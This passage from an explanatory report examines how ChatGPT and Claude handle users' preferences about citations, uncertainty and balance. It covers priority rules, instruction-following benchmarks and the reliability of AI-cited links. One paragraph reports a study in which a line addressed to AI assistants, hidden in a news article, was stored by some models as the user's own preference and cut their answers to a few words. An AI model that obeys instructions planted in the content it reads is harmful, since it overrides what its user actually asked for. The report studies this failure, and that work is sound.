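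This comparison partly reflects the choice of documents. The Model Spec describes intended behaviour in general, while a model card mostly reports tests of one model. Marking passages also shows only which subjects a company has written about, and a company can write at length about balance even if its models give one-sided answers.

The audit of ChatGPT and Claude is more informative. Both had custom instructions and projects, which are workspaces with their own instructions and files. ChatGPT also had memory, and Claude had a menu of writing styles. Clark and colleagues found no controls for citations, uncertainty or balance, and no way to check whether the assistant had applied a preference. As an example of a missing control, they cite a change listed in ChatGPT's release notes that made it less likely to refuse questions. OpenAI made the change for everyone, and individual users had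 no setting to reverse it.

### The settings in 2026

In February 2025, OpenAI described its models' default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". ChatGPT users can now choose More, Default or Less for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, current in December 2026. These choices apply to current and new chats, alongside a selected personality, custom instructions and saved memories.

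Each menu is a structured control, meaning a menu, switch, slider or form field that sets one named property of the answers. The four menus allow 81 combinations, but none lets a user set a preference about sources, confidence or balance. The medical researcher can ask for fewer emoji with two or three clicks, but has to write a paragraph to state a preference about peer review.

One label could mislead the patient. OpenAI explains that choosing less enthusiasm makes ChatGPT sound "calmer and more objective". In its example, about preparing for a job interview, both versions recommend researching the company, preparing stories or examples, and having questions ready. The less enthusiastic version is flatter in tone and adds a few practical tips, but it offers no more evidence for its advice. A patient who chose this setting in the hope of more objective medical information would have changed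 how the answer sounds, without asking for better evidence. (Whether a change of tone also affects accuracy is a separate question.)

#### Free text in ChatGPT

Users therefore still put their preferences about how an AI presents knowledge into the custom instructions box. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* (September 2026 version) lists a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the other plans. The lower limit is roughly 250 English words, at about six characters per word including spaces. A user who addressed all ten challenges would have about 25 words for each, with none left for their job, location or preferred units.

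The help page is inconsistent about when a change takes effect. In one place, OpenAI says updates apply immediately to all chats, including existing ones, but in another it says they affect only future conversations. Someone who adds a request for citations halfway through a conversation and sees no citations can't tell whether the model didn't follow the request or never received it.

OpenAI also says that people who open a shared link to a conversation can't see its owner's custom instructions. This protects privacy, but it can mislead readers. Suppose the policy analyst has told ChatGPT to emphasise the drawbacks of rent control and sends a council member a link to the answer. The council member would see what looks like an ordinary answer, with no sign of the instruction.

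Unless users opt out, OpenAI uses information from custom instructions to improve its models, including teaching them to adapt "without overdoing it". A familiar problem with standing instructions is that models apply them where they don't fit. For example, a request for peer-reviewed papers suits a question about kidney disease much better than one about where to have lunch.

#### From styles to skills in Claude

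Anthropic has moved away from offering styles in a menu. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* described three ways to personalize Claude: account-wide instructions, project instructions, and styles, which mainly concerned tone and format. By June, Anthropic had announced in *Styles are moving to skills* that it would remove the styles menu and three of its default styles, Concise, Explanatory and Formal. It would keep the Learning style as a skill that users have to add from a directory, and would convert users' own styles to skills.

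In this system, a custom style becomes a skill, which is a saved set of instructions that stays off until the user switches it on in the settings. The user then calls it with a typed command. For a style named "concise pirate", the command is "/concise-pirate-style". Anthropic suggests that people who don't want to use skills describe the same behaviour in their account-wide instructions.

Skills have an advantage for epistemic preferences because a user can save a long instruction about evidence and call it only when it is relevant. The medical researcher could use a skill when reviewing trials but not when asking about lunch. But a skill is still made of written instructions, so it has the same ambiguities as any other prompt. A new user also has to know that skills exist, whereas a menu shows its options.

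Clark and colleagues recommended structured settings for citations, uncertainty and viewpoints. Since their audit, OpenAI has added structured settings for other properties, and Anthropic has announced that it would replace its own with text. The companies' help pages don't include figures for how many people change a setting. If most people never do, the default settings matter far more than the options users can choose.

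#### Controls for developers

Developers have some options that users lack. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists healthcare configurations that OpenAI released on November 24, 2026 for developers building on its models. Some of them can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return cited findings. This is much closer to what the medical researcher wants than a sentence in a settings box, because it determines where the software looks. The researcher would benefit only by using an application whose developer had chosen that configuration.

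### What OpenAI lets users override

Users can ask for anything, but the company decides which requests its models should follow. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI divides its chain of command into five levels. Users and developers can't change root rules, which mostly prevent serious harm, or system rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age. Developers can change developer-level defaults. The two lowest levels, user and guideline, matter most for epistemic preferences.

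Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. Either an explicit instruction or an implicit cue, such as the context or the user's history, can override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even though the user never mentioned swearing.

| Default behaviour | Level | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
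| Express uncertainty when it matters | Guideline | An instruction or a cue |
| Ask for clarification when appropriate | Guideline | An instruction or a cue |
| Engage with controversial topics | Guideline | An instruction or a cue |
| Do not mislead the user | User | An explicit instruction |
| Do not change a factual answer to agree with the user | User | An explicit instruction |

OpenAI prefers to write its rules as guidelines where it can, to avoid being paternalistic, but people may then override a guideline without meaning to. Like the pirate request, "Act as the most qualified expert" could do this if the model treats an expert's manner as a reason to hedge less.

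The levels are also hard to keep apart, because the same word can fall under two of them. Suppose the evidence makes inflammation 80 percent likely and the patient's message is short and impatient. The model might take the tone as a cue to drop "probably", a choice that falls under a guideline. But "It comes from inflammation" could mislead the patient, and only an explicit instruction can override the rule against misleading people.

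#### Uncertainty

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The model should normally use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" and give percentages only when asked, so a patient who wants a number has to know to ask for one.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next, and whether hedging is worthwhile depends on those differences.

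Suppose a confident answer scores 4 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, a hedged answer scores 3 if true and 1 if false, and no answer scores 2. If the claim has probability q of being true, a confident answer scores 4q on average, a hedged answer scores 1 + 2q, and no answer scores 2. The confident answer scores highest when q is above 0.5, and no answer scores highest when q is below 0.5. All three tie at 0.5, so with these scores hedging is never the single best choice.

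If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead of 0, the average for a confident answer becomes 8q − 4, and hedging is best when q is between 0.5 and about 0.83. Both sets of scores follow OpenAI's ranking, but at 80 percent the patient should get a flat statement under the first set and a qualified one under the second.

OpenAI asks for more explicit uncertainty when a mistake could cause serious harm, which supports the second set for medical questions. But the model has to infer the stakes from what the patient has written, and a patient about to change a treatment may send the same message as one who is only curious.

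#### Viewpoints

The October 2025 text gives the policy analyst a good deal of freedom. The model should give a balanced answer by default, but it should generally argue for any position when asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, which is close to the analyst's own work, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three stories, and the approved response makes the case without adding the other side. In another, a frustrated user says, "I don't want to hear about both sides!" The model should explain that balance is its default and then use the user's framing for the rest of the conversation.

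The balanced default does not apply to questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. OpenAI wants a clear answer to these, without "false neutrality", and gives the example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

Developers can also turn off balance for their users. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks for its opinion gets an argument against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, but it generally allows this kind of customization. Some forms of deliberate deception do break its usage policies.

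OpenAI says that customization and personalization in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, should never override principles above the guideline level. This is hard to reconcile with the levels, because user-level defaults are above guidelines and users can explicitly override them. OpenAI may mean changes that it makes itself, or preferences that the software infers. If "customization" includes custom instructions, though, the analyst could ask for a one-sided answer in a message but not set that as a standing preference.

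#### Whether people agree with the defaults

OpenAI has some evidence that its rules match public opinion. In an August 2025 study, it compared people's views with the rankings of a model applying the Model Spec and found about 80 percent agreement on average. Agreement was high for the principles on expressing uncertainty and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

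This supports the defaults as a starting point, but an average can't show how many individuals would prefer something else. People may agree that a model should express uncertainty and still want different amounts of it. The political disagreements also matter to the analyst, whose questions about rent control may fall where the rules matched public opinion least.

### The changes of August and October 2026

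OpenAI made a smaller revision before the reorganization in October. Its *Model Release Notes* for August 18, 2026 mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October 2025 text already told models to say when they could not follow an instruction, and to follow the rest if possible. So if no peer-reviewed paper on a new drug exists, the model should tell the medical researcher that, and should not present a press release as a substitute.

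The October 29 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec changed the document's organization more than users' rights under it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Users can still override user-level defaults and guidelines in the same ways. Mowshowitz lists the passage about customization in consumer products among the unchanged principles, so the analyst's problem remains.

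OpenAI may have changed how directly its model can answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. In the 2025 text, one approved response to a user who insisted that the model pick a side was to flip an imaginary coin, which would be of little use to an analyst who wanted to know which argument was stronger.

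Newsroom America reports that one of the five values in the new text is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Another is human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These aims can conflict with a request as simple as the patient asking for an answer with no maybes. Leaving out the uncertainty follows the patient's choice but may weaken their ability to make their next choice.

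OpenAI's new text addresses this kind of conflict in general terms. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out information or consequences that could change the user's mind, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. This suggests briefly warning the patient that the cause is uncertain, then letting the patient decide how much detail to hear. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases, which could well include the patient's request.

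Anthropic's comparable document is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. Rules with stated levels of authority help users find out in advance what they may change, although this isn't always clear, as when hedging overlaps with honesty. A character-based approach relies more on the model's judgment in each case.

OpenAI's new guidance on context also relies on judgment. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralizing, overriding details of the request or revealing private information. Where possible, it should use that history silently or naturally. This avoids tedious announcements but makes inferred preferences hard to notice and correct. The medical researcher might get simplified summaries because of an earlier conversation about explaining kidney disease to a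 relative, and nothing in the answer would show why.

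## Why does a written instruction not settle how the answer comes out?

Suppose the policy analyst types "Cite reputable sources and be balanced" into ChatGPT's custom instructions box. A week later, the analyst asks whether rent control reduces the supply of housing. The request can go wrong in five ways. The analyst may not know what to ask for, the wording is vague, other instructions compete with it, the model may drop one requirement among many, and the model's training makes it tend towards a familiar form of answer.

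### Knowing what to ask for

The analyst probably wants more than those six words express, perhaps a briefing that neither landlords nor tenants could call slanted, with figures that council members can trace. Researchers who study how people use computers often describe the difficulty of turning such a wish into a result using two terms from Donald Norman, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to do something with a product, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of interpreting what the product returns. In a word processor, people can often work out what to do by looking through the menus. A chat box has no menu of possible requests, so the analyst has to think of an option before asking for it.

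Subramonyam and colleagues call this newer problem the "gulf of envisioning" in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) and divide it into three gaps. The capability gap concerns what the model can do. The analyst may not know, for example, whether the assistant can read paywalled economics papers. The instruction gap concerns how to word the request, and the intentionality gap concerns what to expect and how to judge the result. Someone who has never seen an answer that grades each study by its design is unlikely to ask for one and won't notice that the grades are missing.

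People also leave out things they do know. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to reproduce complete instructions through a chat interface. They conveyed the whole instruction only 34 percent of the time, even though, unlike the analyst, they did not have to work out the request themselves.

### What the words leave open

An instruction can contain both requirements and preferences. A requirement rules out some answers, while a preference ranks the acceptable ones. An answer without citations fails the requirement to "cite", for example, but the analyst might prefer a central bank's study to a think tank's brief without wanting to exclude the brief. The wording doesn't show whether "reputable" is a requirement or a preference. If the analyst means it as a requirement and the model treats it as a preference, the model will cite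 the brief whenever the search tool finds nothing better.

Even a short instruction can have many readings. Imagine that four points are open, each with two equally likely answers:

- whether newspapers count as reputable;
- whether every claim needs a citation or only the main ones;
- whether each view gets equal space or space in proportion to its evidence;
- whether the views are those of economists only or also of tenants and landlords.

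That makes 2⁴ = 16 readings, and an answer could follow any of them and still fit the six words.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, formally define this kind of ambiguity and have models ask questions that narrow the set of viable answers. The best question has the largest expected information gain. Here, a question about any of the four points provides one bit of information, cutting sixteen readings to eight. If the model could already predict the reply with 90 percent confidence, the question would provide only about 0.47 bits, and the model should ask about something else. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that models narrowed the task more effectively when they reasoned about the possible answers than when they reasoned only about the questions. But four questions are a lot to answer when someone wants a quick reply, and people write standing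 instructions partly to avoid such questions.

Without a clarifying question, the model has to guess what the user left out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They compiled 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, then wrote prompts that stated only some of them and checked whether models met all of them. In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The figure was 70.7 percent for format requirements but only 22.9 percent for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather.

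Many epistemic preferences are conditional. The medical researcher may want a warning if the only evidence is a preprint, and the analyst may want a note if economists disagree. Yang and colleagues didn't test requests like these, but their results suggest that a model would be worse at guessing them than at guessing that someone wants a summary at the top.

Wording matters too, even when the meaning stays the same. Kutomanov's review *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test by Dong and colleagues that presented each task in several close variants, some of them paraphrases. A model got credit only if it handled every variant. GPT-5 was the most robust model tested, and its score still fell by 18.3 percent.

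One remedy is to write down how to check the answer. *Specifications* (2024) distinguishes a statement specification, which describes the task, from a solution specification, which says enough to verify the work. The analyst's six words are only a statement specification. A solution specification might ask for a link to a peer-reviewed paper or government dataset after every figure, and a paragraph each on rents, construction and existing tenants. The answer would be much easier to check, but the analyst would need a new specification for the next question, about bus lanes.

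### When instructions compete

Just before a meeting, the analyst writes, "Two sentences, please: does rent control reduce supply?" Two sentences can hardly hold the balanced account with citations that the custom instructions ask for. According to the summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's February 2025 rule for instructions at the same level of authority was that explicit ones outrank implicit ones, and then later ones outrank earlier ones. If the custom instructions and the message both count as user instructions, the later request for two sentences takes priority.

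Following the latest message is usually sensible, since it is the best evidence of what someone needs now. But the analyst never withdrew the request for sources and might have welcomed a line of links under the answer. The rule gives the later instruction priority without specifying how much of the earlier one to keep.

Companies can also give other product features priority over a user's written instructions. In Mistral's Work product, an active skill takes precedence over custom instructions, according to the French AI company's help page *Set custom instructions*. Custom instructions shape how Work communicates but don't change how its tools run. "Cite reputable sources" could therefore affect which search results the model mentions without changing how the search tool works.

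Models don't always follow the intended order of priority either. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested models with pairs of contradictory constraints, such as answering only in English and answering only in French. Putting one constraint in the system prompt and the other in the user's message did not reliably determine which one the model followed. Those models are old now, but the position of an instruction still has unpredictable effects. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) moved a block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance rose for two of the five models, fell for two others and showed no clear change for Claude Sonnet 5.

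A standing instruction can also conflict with what the user now wants. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) simulated six months of conversations for each of 360 users. Some users mentioned a life event that had changed their preferences but didn't state the new preference. For example, a user who liked Socratic discussion became a chief executive and began to prefer direct frameworks. Models then had to choose, from five options, the response that suited the user's current preference. All 25 models in the main test chose the response that matched the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong options.

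Li and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations for 200 of the questions, and the models scored 27 and 58 percent. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. An analyst who leaves city hall for a tenants' group should therefore update the setting rather than rely on the assistant to infer the move, but has to remember that the setting exists.

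Some stored preferences don't come from the user. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), models summarised a local news article that contained one visible line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the line as the user's preference every time. Gemini's median answer then fell from 482 words to 4, too short to include sources or balance.

### Many requirements and long conversations

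A model can also fail to follow a clear instruction even when nothing conflicts with it. This happens more often as a prompt includes more requirements. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models met single requirements 98.7 percent of the time on average, but GPT-4o averaged 85.0 percent when a prompt contained 19 requirements. Conflicts between requirements explained only part of the drop. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percent, though the request did not obviously conflict with any other requirement.

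Eliav ran a harsher test on newer models in 2026. Each model had to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, mostly about words to include or avoid. The table gives the share of essays that obeyed every rule. The last row shows what that share would be for Claude Sonnet 5 if each additional ten rules were independent of the others and as easy to follow as the first ten.

| Number of rules | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
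|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, if misses only compounded | 93.8% | 88.0% | 77.4% | 59.9% |

The actual decline is much steeper than compounding alone would produce. Extra rules seem to make the other rules harder to follow, or the whole set harder to fit into one short essay. Few people write forty rules, so the first two columns are more relevant to custom instructions. But the user's rules come on top of those in the system prompt, which the user usually can't see or count.

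When constraints are harder, models fail with far fewer of them. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with one to three format constraints, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. On average, the models met every constraint in 33.4 percent of tasks with one constraint, 20.5 percent with two and 12.5 percent with three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.4 percent of all tasks.

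Xu and colleagues also tested requests about tone, audience, scope and the like, which are closer to the analyst's instruction. Models met 90.6 percent of these requests, counted individually. At that rate, an answer subject to seven independent requests would satisfy all of them only about half the time (0.906⁷ ≈ 0.50). The models did slightly better, meeting every request in 53.0 to 76.5 percent of tasks, depending on the model, with an average of 6.8 requests per task.

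The figures for these softer requests may be too high, because other AI models judged most of the answers. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. An AI judge found that 65.7 percent of answers met all ten, while a program that checked the same kind of result exactly found 21.3 percent. Such a program can check word counts and keywords, but not whether an account of rent control is balanced.

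Models may also find an instruction harder to follow when it applies to the whole answer rather than one part. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to draft documents under constraints that applied either to particular sections or to the whole text. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the section tasks and 0.71 on the whole-text tasks, although the latter had far fewer constraints. Claude Fable 5 fell from 0.88 to 0.65. The section tasks also came with an outline, so the comparison isn't clean, and the small model GPT-5 nano did better on the whole-text tasks. Still, the analyst's request to "be balanced" applies to the whole answer, so it may be one of the harder ones to follow.

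#### Does a long conversation weaken an instruction?

Xu and colleagues found no decline between four and ten user turns, and models followed constraints from the opening message as often as recent ones. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found a decline in conversations of 50 turns. Average accuracy fell by 26 percent between the first turn and the last when the user gave one constraint at the start, and by 63 percent when the user added constraints along the way. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The best performer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12 percent with a single constraint and 40 percent with added ones.

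Length is the obvious explanation for the difference, but test design may also contribute. Xu and colleagues supplied the assistant's earlier replies, whereas each model in SEQUOR continued from its own. If a model leaves out citations once, its next input contains an answer without citations, and the model may continue that pattern.

Repeating the instruction can help. In a 2024 study that Kutomanov reviews, restating every requirement at the end of the input raised the share of them that models met by an average of 22.3 percentage points. The analyst could paste the six words into each message, but the custom instructions box was supposed to make that unnecessary.

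### The pull of trained defaults

If raters, or the models that imitate them, tend to favour long answers or neat lists, preference training rewards length and lists even where they add nothing. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found AI judges prefer longer responses.

An instruction shifts the probabilities a model learned in training but doesn't reset them. Suppose a model would answer 90 percent of policy questions with a bulleted list, or odds of 9 to 1. If a request for prose divides those odds by 20, they fall to 0.45 to 1, and the model still uses a list about 31 percent of the time. For a model that started at 50 percent, the same request would reduce lists to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented and real models are more complicated, but this is one way the same instruction could work reliably on one model and often fail on another.

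A model's defaults have the most influence where the instruction leaves something out. "Be balanced" doesn't specify a layout, so a model that tends to make lists may give three bullet points for rent control and three against. The answer looks balanced even if nearly all the evidence supports one side.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models guess format requirements so well because developers train common ones into them. A 2024 update made GPT-4o 48 percent less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't ask for it. This is stronger evidence that trained defaults fill gaps in an instruction than that they override an explicit request.

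Defaults also make some instructions unnecessary. Yang and colleagues took requirements from developers' existing prompts and found that models met 65.2 percent of them even when the prompt left them out. The team then used software to search for the best subset of requirements to state. On a smaller model, this raised average compliance by 3.8 percent and cut prompt length by more than 40 percent. A user who deletes redundant instructions might see a similar benefit, but would first need to find out which are redundant for that model.

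### Offscript: a test of users' own instructions

These benchmarks mostly measure form and style. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) tested instructions that people had written to control how an AI presents knowledge. It started with 115 instructions from the Reddit collection and kept the 65 that neither asked for role-play nor tried to get around safety measures.

Offscript uses one model to audit another. The target, GPT-5 Chat, received a user's instruction as its system prompt. The auditor, GPT-5 Mini, generated questions for the target and adapted later ones to the replies to look for a failure. It flagged the conversation if a reply seemed to break the instruction. The auditor could take up to 20 actions for each instruction and started 2.26 conversations on average. Two expert annotators then judged the flagged conversations.

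The auditor flagged at least one conversation for 55 of the 65 instructions (84.6 percent). The abstract instead gives 86.4 percent of conversations, possibly because two digits were swapped. Both annotators confirmed a violation in 22.2 percent of the flagged conversations, and at least one annotator did in 48.1 percent.

Some of the false alarms came from unfair questions. One user had asked for Australian spellings such as "colour", and the auditor got the target to break the rule by asking it to reproduce American spellings. The confirmed violations often involved complicated instructions. One user wanted short answers to questions in parentheses and full answers to all others, but GPT-5 Chat sometimes answered the questions in parentheses in full too.

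The audited model, GPT-5 Chat, also consistently followed the latest message over the user's standing instruction. When the standing instruction was to be concise and the auditor asked for three paragraphs, the model wrote three paragraphs. This might be correct under OpenAI's rule that later instructions outrank earlier ones. Clark and colleagues leave open which instruction the model should have followed.

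None of these figures is a failure rate for everyday use. The auditor was looking for failures, which should make them more common than in ordinary conversations. But the annotators read only flagged conversations, so the study can't show how many violations the auditor missed.

#### What the annotators' disagreement means

The annotators' Cohen's kappa was reported as 0.38, but the paper's figures aren't quite consistent. Both annotators saw a violation in 22.2 percent of cases and neither did in 51.9 percent, which would mean they agreed in about 74 percent, but the paper lists 61 percent. One annotator saw violations in 39 percent of the conversations and the other in 31 percent. With those shares, 74 percent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.43, and 61 percent gives about 0.15. All three kappa values indicate limited agreement.

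In the earlier study of the Reddit instructions, two experts reached a kappa of 0.89 when they checked which challenges each instruction addressed. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that people can agree on what an instruction is about and still disagree on whether an answer follows it.

The figures of 22.2 and 48.1 percent are therefore not simply low and high estimates of one true violation rate, because annotators can disagree about what counts as a violation. Suppose an answer about rent control spends two paragraphs on economists who oppose it and one on tenants' groups who support it. One annotator might call this unbalanced, while another might think it reflects the evidence. A model that followed instructions more closely could satisfy either annotator but not both, because they want different answers.

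Some of the disagreement may have arisen simply because the annotators had to decide whether following the auditor's latest message counted as breaking the standing instruction. A clear guideline could have brought their judgments closer together.

Many benchmarks avoid this difficulty by choosing requests that are easier to judge. Canaverde and colleagues removed constraints on which their AI judges often disagreed, such as a request for a creative response. "Be balanced" might well have been removed too. Even on the requests about tone and scope that Xu and colleagues kept, pairs of AI judges agreed with kappas of only 0.53 to 0.64. High scores on such benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model follows the requests that matter most to the analyst.

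### Would a more obedient model solve the problem?

Models have improved since GPT-5 Chat, and failures caused by dropped requirements should become less common. One source of improvement is letting a model reason before it answers, which in ComplexIF raised the share of tasks in which Qwen3.5 27B met every format constraint from 22.3 to 37.6 percent. OpenAI reports that compliance with its Model Spec has generally risen across generations, with its later GPT-5 models scoring in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores measure how well the models follow OpenAI's rules, not users' instructions.

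Progress is uneven, though. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on both kinds of task in LIFT. Among the coding agents in *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), stronger models held up better over many turns, but even the best one missed about 20 percent of the constraints.

Even a model that obeyed perfectly would have to choose among sixteen readings of the analyst's six words, and defaults would determine everything the words didn't mention. Perfect obedience would only keep the model from dropping citations because the prompt was long, or from ignoring a request for prose because its training favoured another format. A fixed order of priority would make the outcome of conflicts predictable, but only for a user who knew the order and remembered the settings. The analyst would also get no help with options they had never thought to ask for.

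Following a written instruction can even make an answer worse. In the experiments in *Remembered as Brief*, a user's stored preference for short answers led models to leave out information that was critical to a decision, and 78 to 96 percent of those omissions came with no warning. A patient who once wrote "keep it short" could receive a brief, accurate explanation of raised ferritin that omits the follow-up test they need. The answer would follow the patient's instruction, and without a warning the patient would have no reason to ask for more.

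## What happens when a user asks for sources?

Suppose the medical researcher asks whether a new drug slows kidney disease and adds, "Cite peer-reviewed papers." The answer includes the sentence "The drug slowed the loss of kidney function by a third," followed by a link. The link supports the sentence only if several things are true, and each can fail separately.

| What has to be true | How it can fail | What it takes to notice |
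|---|---|---|
| The claim has a citation | The link belongs to a neighbouring sentence, or there is none | Reading the answer closely |
| The source exists | The model made up the address or the paper | A click, and sometimes a search |
| The reader can open it | The page has gone, or the publisher charges for access | A click |
| The source supports the claim | The paper reports a smaller effect, or tested another drug | Reading the paper |
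| The source is reliable | The trial was badly designed | Knowledge of the subject |

The failures lower in the table are harder to notice. In tests published in 2026, most links opened, but many of the linked pages did not support the claim.

### Missing, invented and dead links

Models that don't search the web can cite sources only from memory, and some models search far more often than others. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 ordinary prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of 1,140 AI answers about mental health, found that 14.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers had no citations, compared with only 0.3 percent of those from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

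*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from models that mostly date from 2025. Some were research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. Across ten systems, 5 to 18 percent of the links did not open. Between 3 and 13 percent of all links did not open and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The paper classed these as invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rate of invented links, 13.3 percent. It gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones.

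A dead link to a page that once existed at least suggests that the system found something. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent were of this kind, but all the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models appeared to be invented.

The archive test wrongly counts a real page as invented if the Wayback Machine never saved it. Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, but this error would make them too high. Amani and colleagues applied the same categories to conversations donated by 613 people and classified only 1 to 2 percent of the cited links as invented. Some of the links classified as invented had come from search results, which suggests that those pages did exist.

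Software can catch most of these failures. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1 percent for each model. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors or charged for access, as many medical journals do.

### Links that do not support the claim

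In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations, then retrieved the cited pages and used an AI judge to compare the claims with them. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
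| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicked on GPT-5.4's links and skimmed the pages would probably be satisfied, although fewer than half of the pages supported the claim. A claim marked unsupported could still be true, because the judge also failed claims that the page didn't mention or where the match was uncertain. The scoring was also strict because it treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it. If the link was meant to support only the last sentence, the model would lose marks for the others.

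Citations became less reliable when models were allowed more searches. Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while nearly all the links still opened and were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, but longer reports with more sentences per citation could also have contributed. A researcher who asks for a very thorough search may need to check the result more carefully.

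Models do much better when they need only one fact. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. More than 70 percent of the errors came from failing to find the right source, and models that found it almost always extracted the correct answer. Asking for last year's vacancy rate is therefore safer than asking for a ten-page briefing on rent control, where the model must combine many sources and track which one supports each sentence.

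Some research agents divide this work among smaller agents, so a finding may be summarised several times before it reaches the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this to a "telephone game" and traces the errors to individual agents. Most of these agents made many mistakes, but those that summarised a single document did not. Targeted fixes raised the share of claims with supporting citations by only 5 percentage points.

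It is hard to tell how much citation accuracy has improved. Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found 30 to 50 percent of statements in AI medical answers may have lacked adequate support. The 2026 figures for leading models are in a similar range, but the questions and scoring rules differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Citations found before and after writing

A system can retrieve sources before it writes the answer or attach them afterwards. If it retrieves them first, they can change what the model writes. For example, if the kidney trial found a reduction of a tenth, the model could report that figure.

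In the second case, the model writes "by a third" from memory, and the software then looks for a page that matches the sentence, so the page had no influence on the claim. The search may also favour pages that agree with the claim, even if most trials found a smaller effect. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built such a system for an experiment. They ran ChatGPT's answer through Google and attached the top one or five results.

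Attaching sources after generating an answer can provide a source for information the model learned in training. If the system is allowed to revise its answer, it can also correct mistakes that the search reveals. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of the two methods that found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness.

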